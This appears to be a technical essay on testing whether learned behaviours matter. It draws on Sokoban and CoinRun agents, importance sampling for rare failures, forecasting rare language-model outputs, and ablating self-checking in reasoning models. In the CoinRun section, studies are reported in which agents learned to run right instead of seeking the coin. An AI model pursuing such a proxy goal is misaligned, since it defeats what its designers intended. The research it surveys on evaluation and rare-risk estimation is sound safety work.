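Policy churn, the change in an agent's preferred actions as its weights update, is a training condition that evaluation removes. Agents in several Atari games learned well without deliberately random actions after the first 2% of training, because the changing policy gave them enough variety. When Schaul and colleagues removed both the random actions and the churn, performance often collapsed. A habit that protects the agent from its own shifting choices might therefore show no benefit when a researcher freezes the weights and tests one checkpoint.

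### Effects too small for evaluation to detect

Training can also favour a behaviour whose benefit is too small to notice in an evaluation of ordinary size, much as natural selection can preserve a gene whose loss no growth assay detects. If the return varies between episodes with standard deviation σ, the average of n independent episodes has a standard error of σ/√n. Ten million training episodes are 100,000 times as many as 100 evaluation episodes, so at the very best they can distinguish effects

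√100,000 ≈ 316

times smaller.

This is an ideal figure. It assumes that training and evaluation both compare whole-episode returns, that the returns vary equally in both, and that episodes are independent. It also assumes that the behaviour has the same effect throughout training and that the agent shows it in half of the episodes. If the agent shows it in a share p of n episodes, the standard error of the difference is

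σ / √(n · p(1 − p))

The standard error is 0.2σ for 100 evaluation episodes split evenly between those with the habit and those without it. For ten million training episodes, 99% of which contain the habit, it is 0.0032σ, or 63 times smaller. It would be 316 times smaller if the training episodes were also split evenly.

The ideal figure also assumes that the algorithm combines evidence from the whole of training as well as a statistician would. Real algorithms adjust the weights after each batch, often discard the data, and collect more with the changed policy. Random variation in later batches can undo a small gain, and updates from other states can overwhelm it. So training can favour effects that evaluation would miss, but this doesn't show that a particular tiny effect explains a behaviour.

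The researcher can also remove much of the variation between episodes by running the intact and ablated policies on the same levels, and more of it by starting both from saved states where the behaviour occurs. A report of "no loss" should include the smallest loss the test could have detected, so that readers can compare it with the size of advantage that training might have favoured.

### The Sokoban agent that walks in circles

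Taufeeque and colleagues trained their Sokoban agent for about two billion steps. No episode lasted more than 120 steps, so the agent played at least 16 million episodes. By the end it solved 99.3% of 1,000 new levels drawn from the same mixture as its training levels, yet it still sometimes walked in a loop before touching a box. Most loops began in the first five steps of a level.

Extra time to plan, which the loops seem to provide, helps the agent avoid moves that it can't undo. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network six thinking steps at the start of each level, it solved an extra 4.7% of levels. The gain was slightly smaller with 16 steps. Levels that the agent solved only with extra time tended to have longer solutions. In the levels it solved only when given six thinking steps, the agent without them put its first box on a target about four steps too early. In one such level,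 the agent pushed a box into a position that blocked another box from reaching its target.

These same six steps removed about three-quarters of the early loops. In the experiment that replaced each loop with an equal number of thinking steps, the agent started no new loop within that many steps in 82.4% of cases. *Pacing Outside the Box*, the plain-language summary by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), gives nearly the same figure as the share of loops that disappeared, but the paper's definition is narrower.

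*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a follow-up by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), explains why more steps help. The network represents a plan as activity on the squares that a box will cross. In each round of computation, it extends possible paths by a few squares, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path hits a wall, the network suppresses it and another can take its place. Repeatedly erasing what 59 plan-carrying parts of the network had stored from earlier steps reduced the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other parts. So the network needs to carry its plan from one step to the next, as it would if it were planning while it walked in a loop. The follow-up reports the 4.7% gain for ten repetitions of the first picture, whereas the 2024 paper reports it for six thinking steps.

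Each step carries a penalty of 0.1 points, and training discounted later rewards by 3% per step, so a six-step loop reduces the value of everything after it by about a sixth. In a level with a 30-step solution, the median length for the training levels, success is worth between five and six discounted points more than failing on the last box, by a rough calculation. Raising the chance of success by 4.7 percentage points would then be worth about 0.3 points, while the penalties for six steps come to almost 0.6, even before counting the delay. This ignores levels that the agent solves faster with extra time, but it suggests that the agent would lose reward by looping at the start of every level.

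Looping can help the agent if it loops mainly when its plan is poor, and there is evidence that it does. Taufeeque and colleagues used a model to read the planned box moves from the network's activity. On hard levels, the model's score, which accounts for both missed and false predictions, was 51% at the start of loops and 68% at comparable moments elsewhere.

A plain removal test would stop the agent from looping without giving it extra time to compensate. Taufeeque and colleagues report no such test, so we can only infer its result. On 100 ordinary levels, the intact agent would fail about once. If the loops prevented one failure in every 200 levels, the test would probably miss this, and the ablated agent would save steps on levels it could solve anyway. The researcher might well conclude that the loops were a slightly wasteful byproduct. Harder levels would be a better test, since the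 agent still failed on 23.4% of the medium-difficulty ones.

The result would also depend on whether the evaluation started with thinking steps. With six, most early loops disappear, and removing the rest would probably have little effect. Thinking steps give the agent what it otherwise gets from looping, just as rich medium supplies the tryptophan that a yeast strain can't make.

Earlier checkpoints would help explain how the loops arose. Most of the benefit of thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps. At 100 million steps, the agent still failed on 4.6% of ordinary levels, more than six times its final rate, so there were many more failures that extra planning time could prevent. To measure how strongly training favoured the loops themselves, a researcher would have to count them at these checkpoints and estimate Δ with and without the extra time.

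Taufeeque and colleagues argue that training would have removed the loops if they only hurt performance, because a second network without memory almost never looped. This is weak evidence, since a network without memory that returned to an earlier state would usually make the same choices again and stay stuck, so training selected against loops much more strongly in the second network. The experiments with thinking steps are better evidence that most of the loops have a function.

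### Causes that training always presented together

Even with a complete record of training, we can't separate two causes that always occurred together. One example is CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the far right. An agent that runs towards the coin earns the same reward in every level as one that just runs right, so we can't tell from visits times advantage which of the two the agent has learned.

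Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on ordinary levels and then moved the coin. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This might not have been visible from the score alone. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and its small lead may only reflect greater skill at staying alive.

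Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some training levels. Doing so in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher percentages reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. If a training run includes even a few such levels, they belong on the list of conditions, because running right and seeking the coin earn different rewards in them.

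Tests outside training can also distinguish between further explanations. An agent that runs right might be heading for the wall at the end of every level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The critic gave its highest predictions when the agent was at the wall, so the policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. Using the critic to infer the agent's goal would therefore have given the wrong answer.

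Such tests show what the agent responds to now, but a behaviour that fails them may still have a selected function. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where it earned a reward for each chest it opened and used up one key per chest. There were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the last chests, which only delayed its reward. Removing its habit of collecting spare keys would improve its discounted return in those mazes, even though the agent collects keys because each one let it open another chest during training.

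## Reaching rare states and measuring the loss there

A condition can be on the researcher's list and still never come up in the test episodes. As with the icy floors, the chance that n independent episodes all miss an event of probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves a 5% chance of this is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate of an event that hasn't occurred in n episodes. After 100 clean episodes, the rate could still be 3%. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, put the usual number of evaluation episodes at about 200, which leaves 1.5%.

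In an ablation, the event to count is a change in the outcome when the behaviour is removed. Suppose a robot loses 1,000 points when it falls, and the intact and ablated policies score the same in all 100 pairs of episodes. Removing the behaviour could still lose as much as 30 points per episode on average. This upper limit applies only to the mix of conditions the researcher sampled.

### An agent that fell once in 110,000 episodes

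Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 episodes, and some agents fail less often than that. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, for about 300,000 episodes each. Each episode started from a different standing pose, and the agent failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. When the poses were chosen at random, the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once, which is more than the agent was trained on.

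The researchers found falls much faster by training a second network to predict the chance of a fall. It learned from records of the agent's training, which included each start pose, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions, and whether it fell. The final agent's own episodes would have contained too few falls to learn from, but earlier and noisier versions fell more often. To test the final agent, the researchers drew 10,000 poses at random and started the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. They repeated this with new poses until it fell.

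They also tried restarting the agent from the poses that had made it fall during training, beginning with the most recent. The table compares these methods on five humanoids and on five agents that steered a car round randomly generated tracks, where hitting a wall counted as failure. It gives the median and range of the expected number of episodes before the first failure, taken over the five agents in each group.

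| How the researchers chose the start | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 1,000 (200–2,700) |
| From failures in training | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | same as at random |
| By predicted risk | 33 (19–56) | 5 (3–11) |

For the median humanoid, the predictor cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, after 70 minutes of training. It helped less when the researchers drew only 1,000 candidate poses at a time, but the median search still took only 173 episodes.

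Replaying old failures can produce no new ones even when the agent still fails in other situations, because it may have learned to cope with the particular poses that once made it fall. This happened with one humanoid, and the researchers had to return to random poses. The driving agents had trained on sharper bends than those on the test tracks, so hardly any of their old failures could occur in the test.

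The predictor works only if earlier agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. In the ideal case, the risk is a product of two factors, g(x) for the pose and h(θ) for the agent. Falls by weak agents then reveal g. Even a large error in h for the final agent multiplies the predicted risk of every pose equally, so the poses stay in the same order. If the final agent has acquired a new way of falling, the records of earlier agents won't help predict those falls.

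### Turning failures into a rate

A first fall after 33 episodes doesn't mean that the agent normally falls once in 33 episodes, since the researchers deliberately started it from difficult poses. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let D(x) be the share of ordinary episodes that start in state x, and q(x) the share of test episodes that do. If Fᵢ is 1 when test episode i ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate over n test episodes is

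p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [D(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · Fᵢ

The ratio D(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) is the episode's weight. If a pose comes up 50 times as often in the tests as in ordinary episodes, a fall from it counts as one fiftieth of a fall.

The weights make the estimate unbiased, which means that it is right on average over many repetitions of the test. If f(x) is the true probability of failing from x, the average value of one term in the sum is

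Σ_x q(x) · [D(x)/q(x)] · f(x) = Σ_x D(x) · f(x)

The q(x) cancels, leaving the failure rate in ordinary episodes. This holds however poor the predictor is, provided q(x) is above zero for every state that can occur and lead to failure. A poor predictor only makes the estimate vary more between tests.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimated failure rate varies least when the sampling distribution q(x) is proportional to D(x)√f(x), where D(x) is the ordinary distribution of starting states and f(x) is the probability of failure from state x. To approximate this, they draw an ordinary pose and accept it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. With 15,000 humanoid episodes, their estimate was within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000 episodes to do as well. For driving, their method needed 750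 episodes and random testing needed 11,000.

Even with the predictor, estimating the humanoid's failure rate took over 400 times as many episodes as finding a single failure. So a researcher who only wants to know whether a behaviour ever matters can stop much sooner than one who wants its average effect.

### Looking for differences between two policies

An ablation calls for a different kind of state. If the robot falls from some pose with or without its crouch, the fall is no evidence about the crouch. What matters is the difference between G, the intact policy's return, and G′, the ablated policy's return from the same start. Putting this difference in place of the failure indicator gives an estimate of the average loss:

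L̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [D(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · (Gᵢ − G′ᵢ)

A predictor can't learn from ordinary training logs where this difference is large, because the logs contain no episodes of the ablated policy. The researcher has to run some earlier checkpoints both intact and ablated, and these checkpoints must already show the behaviour. Otherwise the ablation has nothing to replace, and the difference is always zero.

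Using the detector that defines the behaviour to guide the search takes less computation. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a language model produces some rare output, and they guide their search with a signal that need not match the event exactly. For example, if the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, a search for delete commands will also find attempts that lacked the permissions. This wastes some effort, but every real case includes a delete command. They argue that a signal that misses some real cases does more harm, because the search may never reach them. In an ablation, the detector can't miss any state where the two policies first differ, because the agent takes the replacement action only where the detector reports the behaviour.

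**Restarting from saved states.** Since the two policies act identically until the behaviour first occurs, the researcher can start both from states saved at that point in the intact policy's episodes, much as when estimating Δ at a checkpoint. Without discounting,

average loss = (share of episodes with the behaviour) × (mean difference from the saved states)

If the robot crouches in one episode in a thousand, and those episodes would each score 40 points lower without the crouch, the average loss is 0.04 points per episode. Episodes started from 200 saved states would measure the 40-point loss quite well, whereas 200 ordinary episodes would probably contain no crouch.

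The formula holds only if the researcher keeps the saved states in the proportions in which they arise. The most dramatic states can show that a loss exists, but averaging the loss over only those states overstates it. Measurements from states saved during training give the loss in states the agent used to visit, which can differ greatly from the loss in states it visits now.

Collecting 200 crouches at one per thousand episodes still takes about 200,000 episodes. If the simulator has a setting for the floor, the researcher can instead run 100 pairs on ice and 100 on dry floors, then weight each condition's loss by its frequency D(c) and add the two. This is importance sampling with known weights, so it needs no predictor.

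For example, let the loss be 40 ± 5 points on ice and −0.02 ± 0.01 on dry floors, where crouching wastes a little time. If one episode in a thousand is icy, the average loss is

0.001 × 40 − 0.999 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02

The dry floors now contribute more of the uncertainty than the ice does, so any further episodes should mostly be dry ones. The same runs give the average loss for any other mix of icy and dry episodes. If 5% of episodes were icy when the crouch first spread, the average loss would be 2 points, a hundred times larger. This assumes that the loss on each type of floor was the same then, which the researcher can check by repeating the runs with a checkpoint from that time.

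**Using the same random seed.** Returns vary between episodes for many reasons unrelated to the behaviour. If both policies face the same floor, gusts of wind and sensor errors, much of this variation cancels when the researcher subtracts one return from the other. The variance of the difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ)

where σ is the standard deviation of each return and ρ is the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.95 reduces the variance to a twentieth of what separate runs would give, so a twentieth as many pairs will do.

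He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, compared an original and an improved controller for a four-legged robot on 119,920 pairs of simulated runs with matching seeds. The outcome was the same in more than 99% of pairs. The improved controller succeeded in 681 runs where the original had failed, and failed in 335 where the original had succeeded. The net gain of 346 successes has a standard error of only about 32, but reporting it alone would hide the 335 new failures.

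These counts come from tests that concentrated on risky terrain. After weighting, the estimated failure rate fell from about 3.6 to 1.5 in 10,000. The pairing was also imperfect. The simulator selected terrain partly based on the robot's current state, so two runs with the same seed could get different terrain once the robots had moved differently.

A similar problem arises when the policy and its environment share a random number generator. If the ablated policy draws one fewer number, every later gust of wind changes. Using separate generators prevents this. The average difference between runs is correct either way, but its variance is smaller when both runs have the same wind.

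A single pair of runs is weak evidence even when the seeds match, because in a long walk a slight change in one step can accidentally lead to a fall hundreds of steps later. The researcher should repeat the pair from the same saved state with several seeds and compare the result with the effect of a trivial change, such as moving one leg a few millimetres.

**Searching for the largest difference.** A researcher can also use a predictor or an optimiser to search for the state where the ablation causes the largest loss. This can prove that a loss exists, but without weights it gives no information about how often the loss occurs. The largest of many noisy differences is usually an overestimate, so the researcher should rerun that state with new seeds and report the loss from those runs only. The conclusion must also account for the number of states tried.

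### States that the agent could never reach

An optimiser that can set every joint angle and speed may put the robot in a position that no floor, gust or earlier mistake would produce. Losing the crouch may be disastrous there, but that can't explain why training favoured the crouch. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that optimised searches of language models can find cases too rare ever to come up in use. Such a search can also miss cases that do come up.

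Uesato and colleagues took about 60 million start poses from 100,000 runs of a separately trained agent, leaving out the first ten seconds of each run and any run that ended in failure. The tested agent wouldn't necessarily reach those poses, though, so the safest states for an ablation are those that the policy or one of its own checkpoints has visited.

The network's memory has to match the state as well. If the simulator restarts halfway across an icy floor with the memory blank, the robot has no record of the ice it has already crossed, and it may fall for a reason unrelated to crouching.

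### Weights that hide what the test has missed

Importance sampling becomes unreliable when a few episodes carry most of the weight. A common check is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of episode i. It equals the number of episodes when all the weights are the same. He and colleagues ran 50 trials on a physical robot arm, and the effective sample size of their weights was 12.44.

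A simple precaution is to draw a share ε of the starts from the ordinary distribution D. Then q(x) is at least εD(x), so no weight can exceed 1/ε, which is 10 when ε is 10%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a mixture of this kind for language models that rarely make mistakes on a benchmark, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses one to certify a controller's starting states.

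This limit applies to a single choice per episode. If the researcher makes the wind more dangerous at every step, the episode's weight is the product of a hundred or more ratios. Even if each ratio has a mean square of only 1.05, the product over 100 independent steps has a mean square of about 131, so 1,000 weighted episodes are equivalent to roughly eight unweighted ones. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) describes two standard remedies. Weighting each reward only by the ratios up to that step reduces the variance and keeps the estimate unbiased. Capping the ratios reduces the variance further but introduces some bias.

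Old logs of the intact policy usually can't replace new runs of the ablated one, again because the weights are products of ratios. If the intact agent pauses at a corner 99% of the time and the ablated agent always walks on, each corner where the logged agent walked on multiplies the episode's weight by 100. With three corners, about one logged episode in a million would have a weight of a million, and the rest would have a weight of zero.

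The most dangerous error leaves no trace in the weights. Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

Var(p̂) = (p²/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here p is the true probability of the event, and r is the share of test runs in which it occurs. The quantity χ² measures how much the mix of event cases in the tests differs from the natural mix. It is zero if the tests make every case more common by the same factor.

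Suppose the robot is equally likely to fall by slipping or by tripping, but the test runs are sampled so that every run ends in a fall and only one in a thousand is a trip. In a test of 100 runs, there is a 90% chance that all the falls are slips. If they all have the same weight, the effective sample size is 100, the maximum, yet the estimated rate is half the true one. The formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.6 times the true rate, but the researcher can't tell this from those 100 runs. Yang and colleagues write that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three separate regions of failure, where an adaptive sampler can easily miss the third.

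A predictor can miss a whole kind of failure for the same reason. In a small classification experiment, He and colleagues repeatedly trained a network on one of ten exceptional regions. It scored 45% on the other nine, about chance, compared with 77% for a network that had seen all ten. The second network did worse on ordinary cases because the researchers kept the total number of examples fixed and gave it less variety in those cases.

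Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the predictor, which at most doubles the amount of testing. But if the predictor doesn't help find some kind of failure, only the random tests protect against it. If n random episodes produce no such failure, the upper bound on its rate is again 3/n.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people use language models so heavily that events developers never saw are likely to become prominent after release. Jones and colleagues try to forecast such events from a small sample. For each query, they measure the probability of an unwanted behaviour in the model's answer, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous substance. This probability can be one in a million, far too low to show up in a single answer, but they can often calculate it directly because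 a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

They then look at how the highest probability grows as the number of queries, n, increases. If pₙ is the level that one query in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

−log pₙ = C · n^(−b)

and fit the constants C and b to the ten highest values in the sample. For example, say that the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula implies that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast for 100,000 queries is then about one in 60.

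When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse tests of the riskiest query, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. The forecasts depend on only ten values, so they are sensitive to which queries are in the sample.

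A researcher could apply the same idea to an ablation by estimating, for each starting state, the probability that removing the behaviour changes the outcome. Robot simulators don't usually output such probabilities, so measuring a small one would take many runs from each state. The forecast would also apply only to new states of the same kind as those tested, because Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution.

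Another group of methods reaches a rare event in stages. If one in ten of the episodes that reach each stage goes on to the next, nine stages lead to an event with a probability of one in a billion. At each stage, the researcher copies the episodes that have gone furthest and continues each copy with new random numbers. The copies share the original's weight, so the final estimate still refers to ordinary episodes. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do this with partly written answers in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They use the model's internal activity to judge which answers are most likely to lead to the event, and they draw all the text from the original model.

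Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also work in stages, but they generate internal activity directly rather than generating text. They draw it from a statistical model fitted to the activity that real inputs produce. If the fit is poor, then, as with putting a robot in an impossible pose, the estimate may include internal states that no input would cause.

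Yang and colleagues instead change the language model's weights until the event becomes common, then correct for the change with importance sampling. They tested this on more than 300 artificial events whose true probabilities they could check. In the tests that were easiest to verify, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even counting the training of the altered model. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller of their two models, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. This is accurate enough to tell a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to compare two policies whose probabilities differ by a factor of two.

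Parulekar and Liu also found that the best estimator depends on which errors matter more. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat the strongest alternative on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, the alternative could do better because it tended to overestimate. Some older methods that search for inputs returned exactly zero for the rarest events because they found no input that caused the event. A researcher should treat such a zero as a failed search, especially before removing a behaviour that may prevent accidents.

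## Removing self-checking from reasoning models

Some language models write out long reasoning before they answer, and they often stop to recheck a step, writing "wait" or "let me check". According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the company DeepSeek reported that this habit emerged while it trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The reward in such training depends mainly on whether the final answer is correct, so it seems natural that training favoured the habit because it catches mistakes.

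In the models that *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) examined, steps that verify or reconsider earlier work often made up a third or more of the reasoning. Several groups have therefore tried removing such steps to save computing time, and most report that average accuracy on standard benchmarks hardly changes. Whether this means that checking does nothing depends on exactly what they removed and how often the test problems called for a check.

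### Blocking the words

The simplest method is to stop the model from writing the words that introduce a check. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) ran the model QwQ-32B 32 times on a mathematics competition and listed frequent words in its output. The list includes "wait", "hmm", "check" and "verify", along with more general words such as "but", "now" and "any". They then lowered the score of every token containing a listed word so much that a model would almost never choose it and would use its next-best token instead.

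The table shows accuracy before and after blocking, in percent. AMC and AIME are American school competitions, and AIME is the harder one.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 13–16% |

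AIME 2024 has 30 problems and QwQ-32B attempted each one five times, so its drop amounts to three answers out of 150. A real loss of a few points could easily go unnoticed in tests this small.

Other models lost more accuracy. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, which reasons about images, fell from 34.75% to 27.5% on EMMA-mini. Wang and colleagues also tested three smaller Qwen3 models trained by distillation (imitating text from a stronger model). These models lost about as little accuracy as Qwen3-32B on AMC, but they lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to distillation, since Qwen3-32B was trained by reinforcement learning. But the distilled models are also smaller, so size may explain some or all of the difference.

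Blocking the words doesn't remove the behaviour. In one example, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false solution to an equation and substituted its answer back into the original equations. Wang and colleagues say that their method leaves self-reflection possible, and suggest that it mainly removes unnecessary checks. Their list of blocked words, which corresponds to the detector in the maze agent example, misses checks phrased differently and catches ordinary uses of "but".

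In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) repeated the experiment on two distilled models with a broader list of words. Blocking the words raised the larger model's score on three of four benchmarks and lowered it from 91.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The smaller model's score fell from 15.1% to 10.1% on AIME 2024. Blocking random words instead, as a control, generally did more harm.

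The researchers also asked another language model to judge whether the answers still contained checking. On GSM8K, almost none of the larger model's reflective answers lost their checks when the words were blocked, but many did when the researchers instead told the model to write formally and avoid the words. Accuracy then fell to 87.7%. The instruction itself may explain the drop, rather than the loss of checking, because accuracy was 87.6% in the control where the instruction named random words.

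A limit of 4,096 tokens per answer makes the gains hard to interpret. The larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, scored 21.6% on AIME 2024 without blocking. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model scored 52.1% on the same competition and needed 7,259 tokens on average to reach its first answer. Many of the unblocked attempts in the 2026 study must therefore have hit the limit before finishing. If blocking the words shortened the reasoning, it could have raised the score simply by letting the model finish.

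Disabling the internal activity that leads to the words gives a similar result. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) built an approximation of the same 7B model in which thousands of small components account for what distillation had changed. Removing the 2.4% of components that lead to words like "wait" shortened answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same activity in the original model slightly reduced accuracy.

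### Stopping after the first answer

Kang and colleagues defined the behaviour by where it occurs in the reasoning instead of by its vocabulary. They used a language model to find every line that presents an answer to the problem, and counted everything after the first such line as reflection. This includes later checks in any wording but excludes checks before the first answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) similarly separates two uses of "wait". The word tends to introduce a change of direction before the model's confidence in its answer jumps, and a second look at a finished result afterwards.

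Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer or rewrote a correct answer in another form. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a correct one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

They also removed the reflection directly from Qwen3-8B. A small network detected the first answer and ended the reasoning there, and the model then wrote its final response. This prevents compensation much better than blocking words does, because the model has little chance to keep checking in different words. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and the reasoning became 30% shorter. When a second network selected problems on which the model could continue to its third answer, the loss shrank to 2.9 points.

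### When the first answer is wrong

Reflection after a first answer can correct it only if it is wrong. Let w be the share of first answers that are wrong, c the share of those that reflection corrects, and s the share of correct first answers that it spoils. Its average benefit is

w · c − (1 − w) · s

Kang and colleagues report the accuracy of both first and final answers, and the difference between them is this benefit. Setting s to zero gives the smallest correction rate that could have produced it. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong 7.8% of the time and its final accuracy was 5.2 points higher:

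0.078 × 0.67 ≈ 0.052

So reflection corrected at least two-thirds of the wrong first answers. Removing it would lower accuracy by 5.2 points on average, but by 67 points on the problems where the first answer was wrong. On easier problems, where only 1% of the same model's first answers were wrong, the average loss would be about 0.7 points, which few benchmarks are large enough to detect.

The same calculation gives very different results for the other problem sets.

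| Problem set | First answers wrong | Gain from continuing, in points | Smallest possible correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 18.3% | 0.4 | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 32.1% | 2.9 | 9% |
| AMC | 8.4% | 1.2 | 14% |
| Olympiad Bench | 27.3% | 7.6 | 28% |
| MATH-500 | 7.8% | 5.2 | 67% |

The MATH-500 figure is based on only 39 wrong first answers, and some of those may have been intermediate results. People who checked the extraction method judged about 6% of the extracted answers to be mistakes. When the method takes an intermediate result for the first answer, the model appears to make an error and then correct it. If this happened in 3% of solutions, the true rate of wrong first answers would be 4.8%, the true gain 2.2 points, and the correction rate 46%, which is still a large effect among solutions with a wrong first answer.

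The direct removal experiment agrees with the comparison of first and final answers on the average loss, but not on the losses for individual problem sets. Stopping at the first answer lowered the average score over the five sets by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points that the comparison gives for the same model. But it lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.0 points, compared with 5.2 in the comparison, and the AIME 2024 score by 4.2 points, compared with 0.4. The detector may sometimes have stopped the reasoning too early or too late, and AIME has only 30 problems a year.

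### Difficult problems and correctable mistakes

Several groups divided their results by difficulty, which seems a reasonable way to look for a hidden benefit. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) penalised words such as "wait" in a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights and found minimal loss in performance at each of five difficulty levels. *ReflCtrl* (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it reflect less. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 points on the 60 MATH-500 problems that the model normally solved less than half the time.

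But difficulty is a poor substitute for knowing whether the first answer was wrong. A model may fail on a hard problem because it can't find the method, in which case checking won't help, or it may make an arithmetic slip on an easy problem that it can correct. The correction rates for Qwen3-8B fit this explanation, since they are lowest on AIME and highest on MATH-500. *ReflCtrl* likewise suggests that reflection doesn't help much on the hardest questions. If *ReflCtrl* used the same answers both to pick the hard problems and as the baseline, the baseline would also be too low by chance, which could hide a small loss.

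This complicates a common argument that the models check in the wrong places. Kang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 successive answers per problem on MATH-500 and 4.3 on AIME 2024, and *Self-Verification Dilemma* also found the highest proportion of reflective steps on MATH-500. Most of that checking is unnecessary, because most first answers there are right. But the model isn't told which ones are wrong, and the wrong ones seem to be easier to correct than those on AIME.

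Comparing solutions with and without a shift in strategy can also be misleading. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined over a million solutions from small models at many stages of reinforcement learning. About 6.3% contained a clear shift in strategy, and those solutions were typically less accurate. But a model is more likely to change strategy when its solution is already going wrong, so this doesn't show that the shifts caused the errors.

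The same researchers also added the behaviour. They gave the model its problem again with an instruction beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider", and looked separately at the fifth of cases where it had been least certain about its next tokens. In those cases, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.4 points. Measuring how much of this gain comes from reconsidering would require a comparison with a second attempt made without the instruction.

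The result also depends on what the researchers score. *REIN* (2026) trained versions of a model to reflect for one, two or three rounds on GSM8K problems, with the option of declining to answer. Going from one round to three reduced a measure of false answers from 0.11 to 0.06. But the model answered fewer questions, and its effective accuracy fell from 85.0% to 77.9%. Researchers who scored only accuracy would conclude that the extra checking was harmful, even though it might be worth keeping if the main aim was to avoid false answers.

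### Where the passages come from

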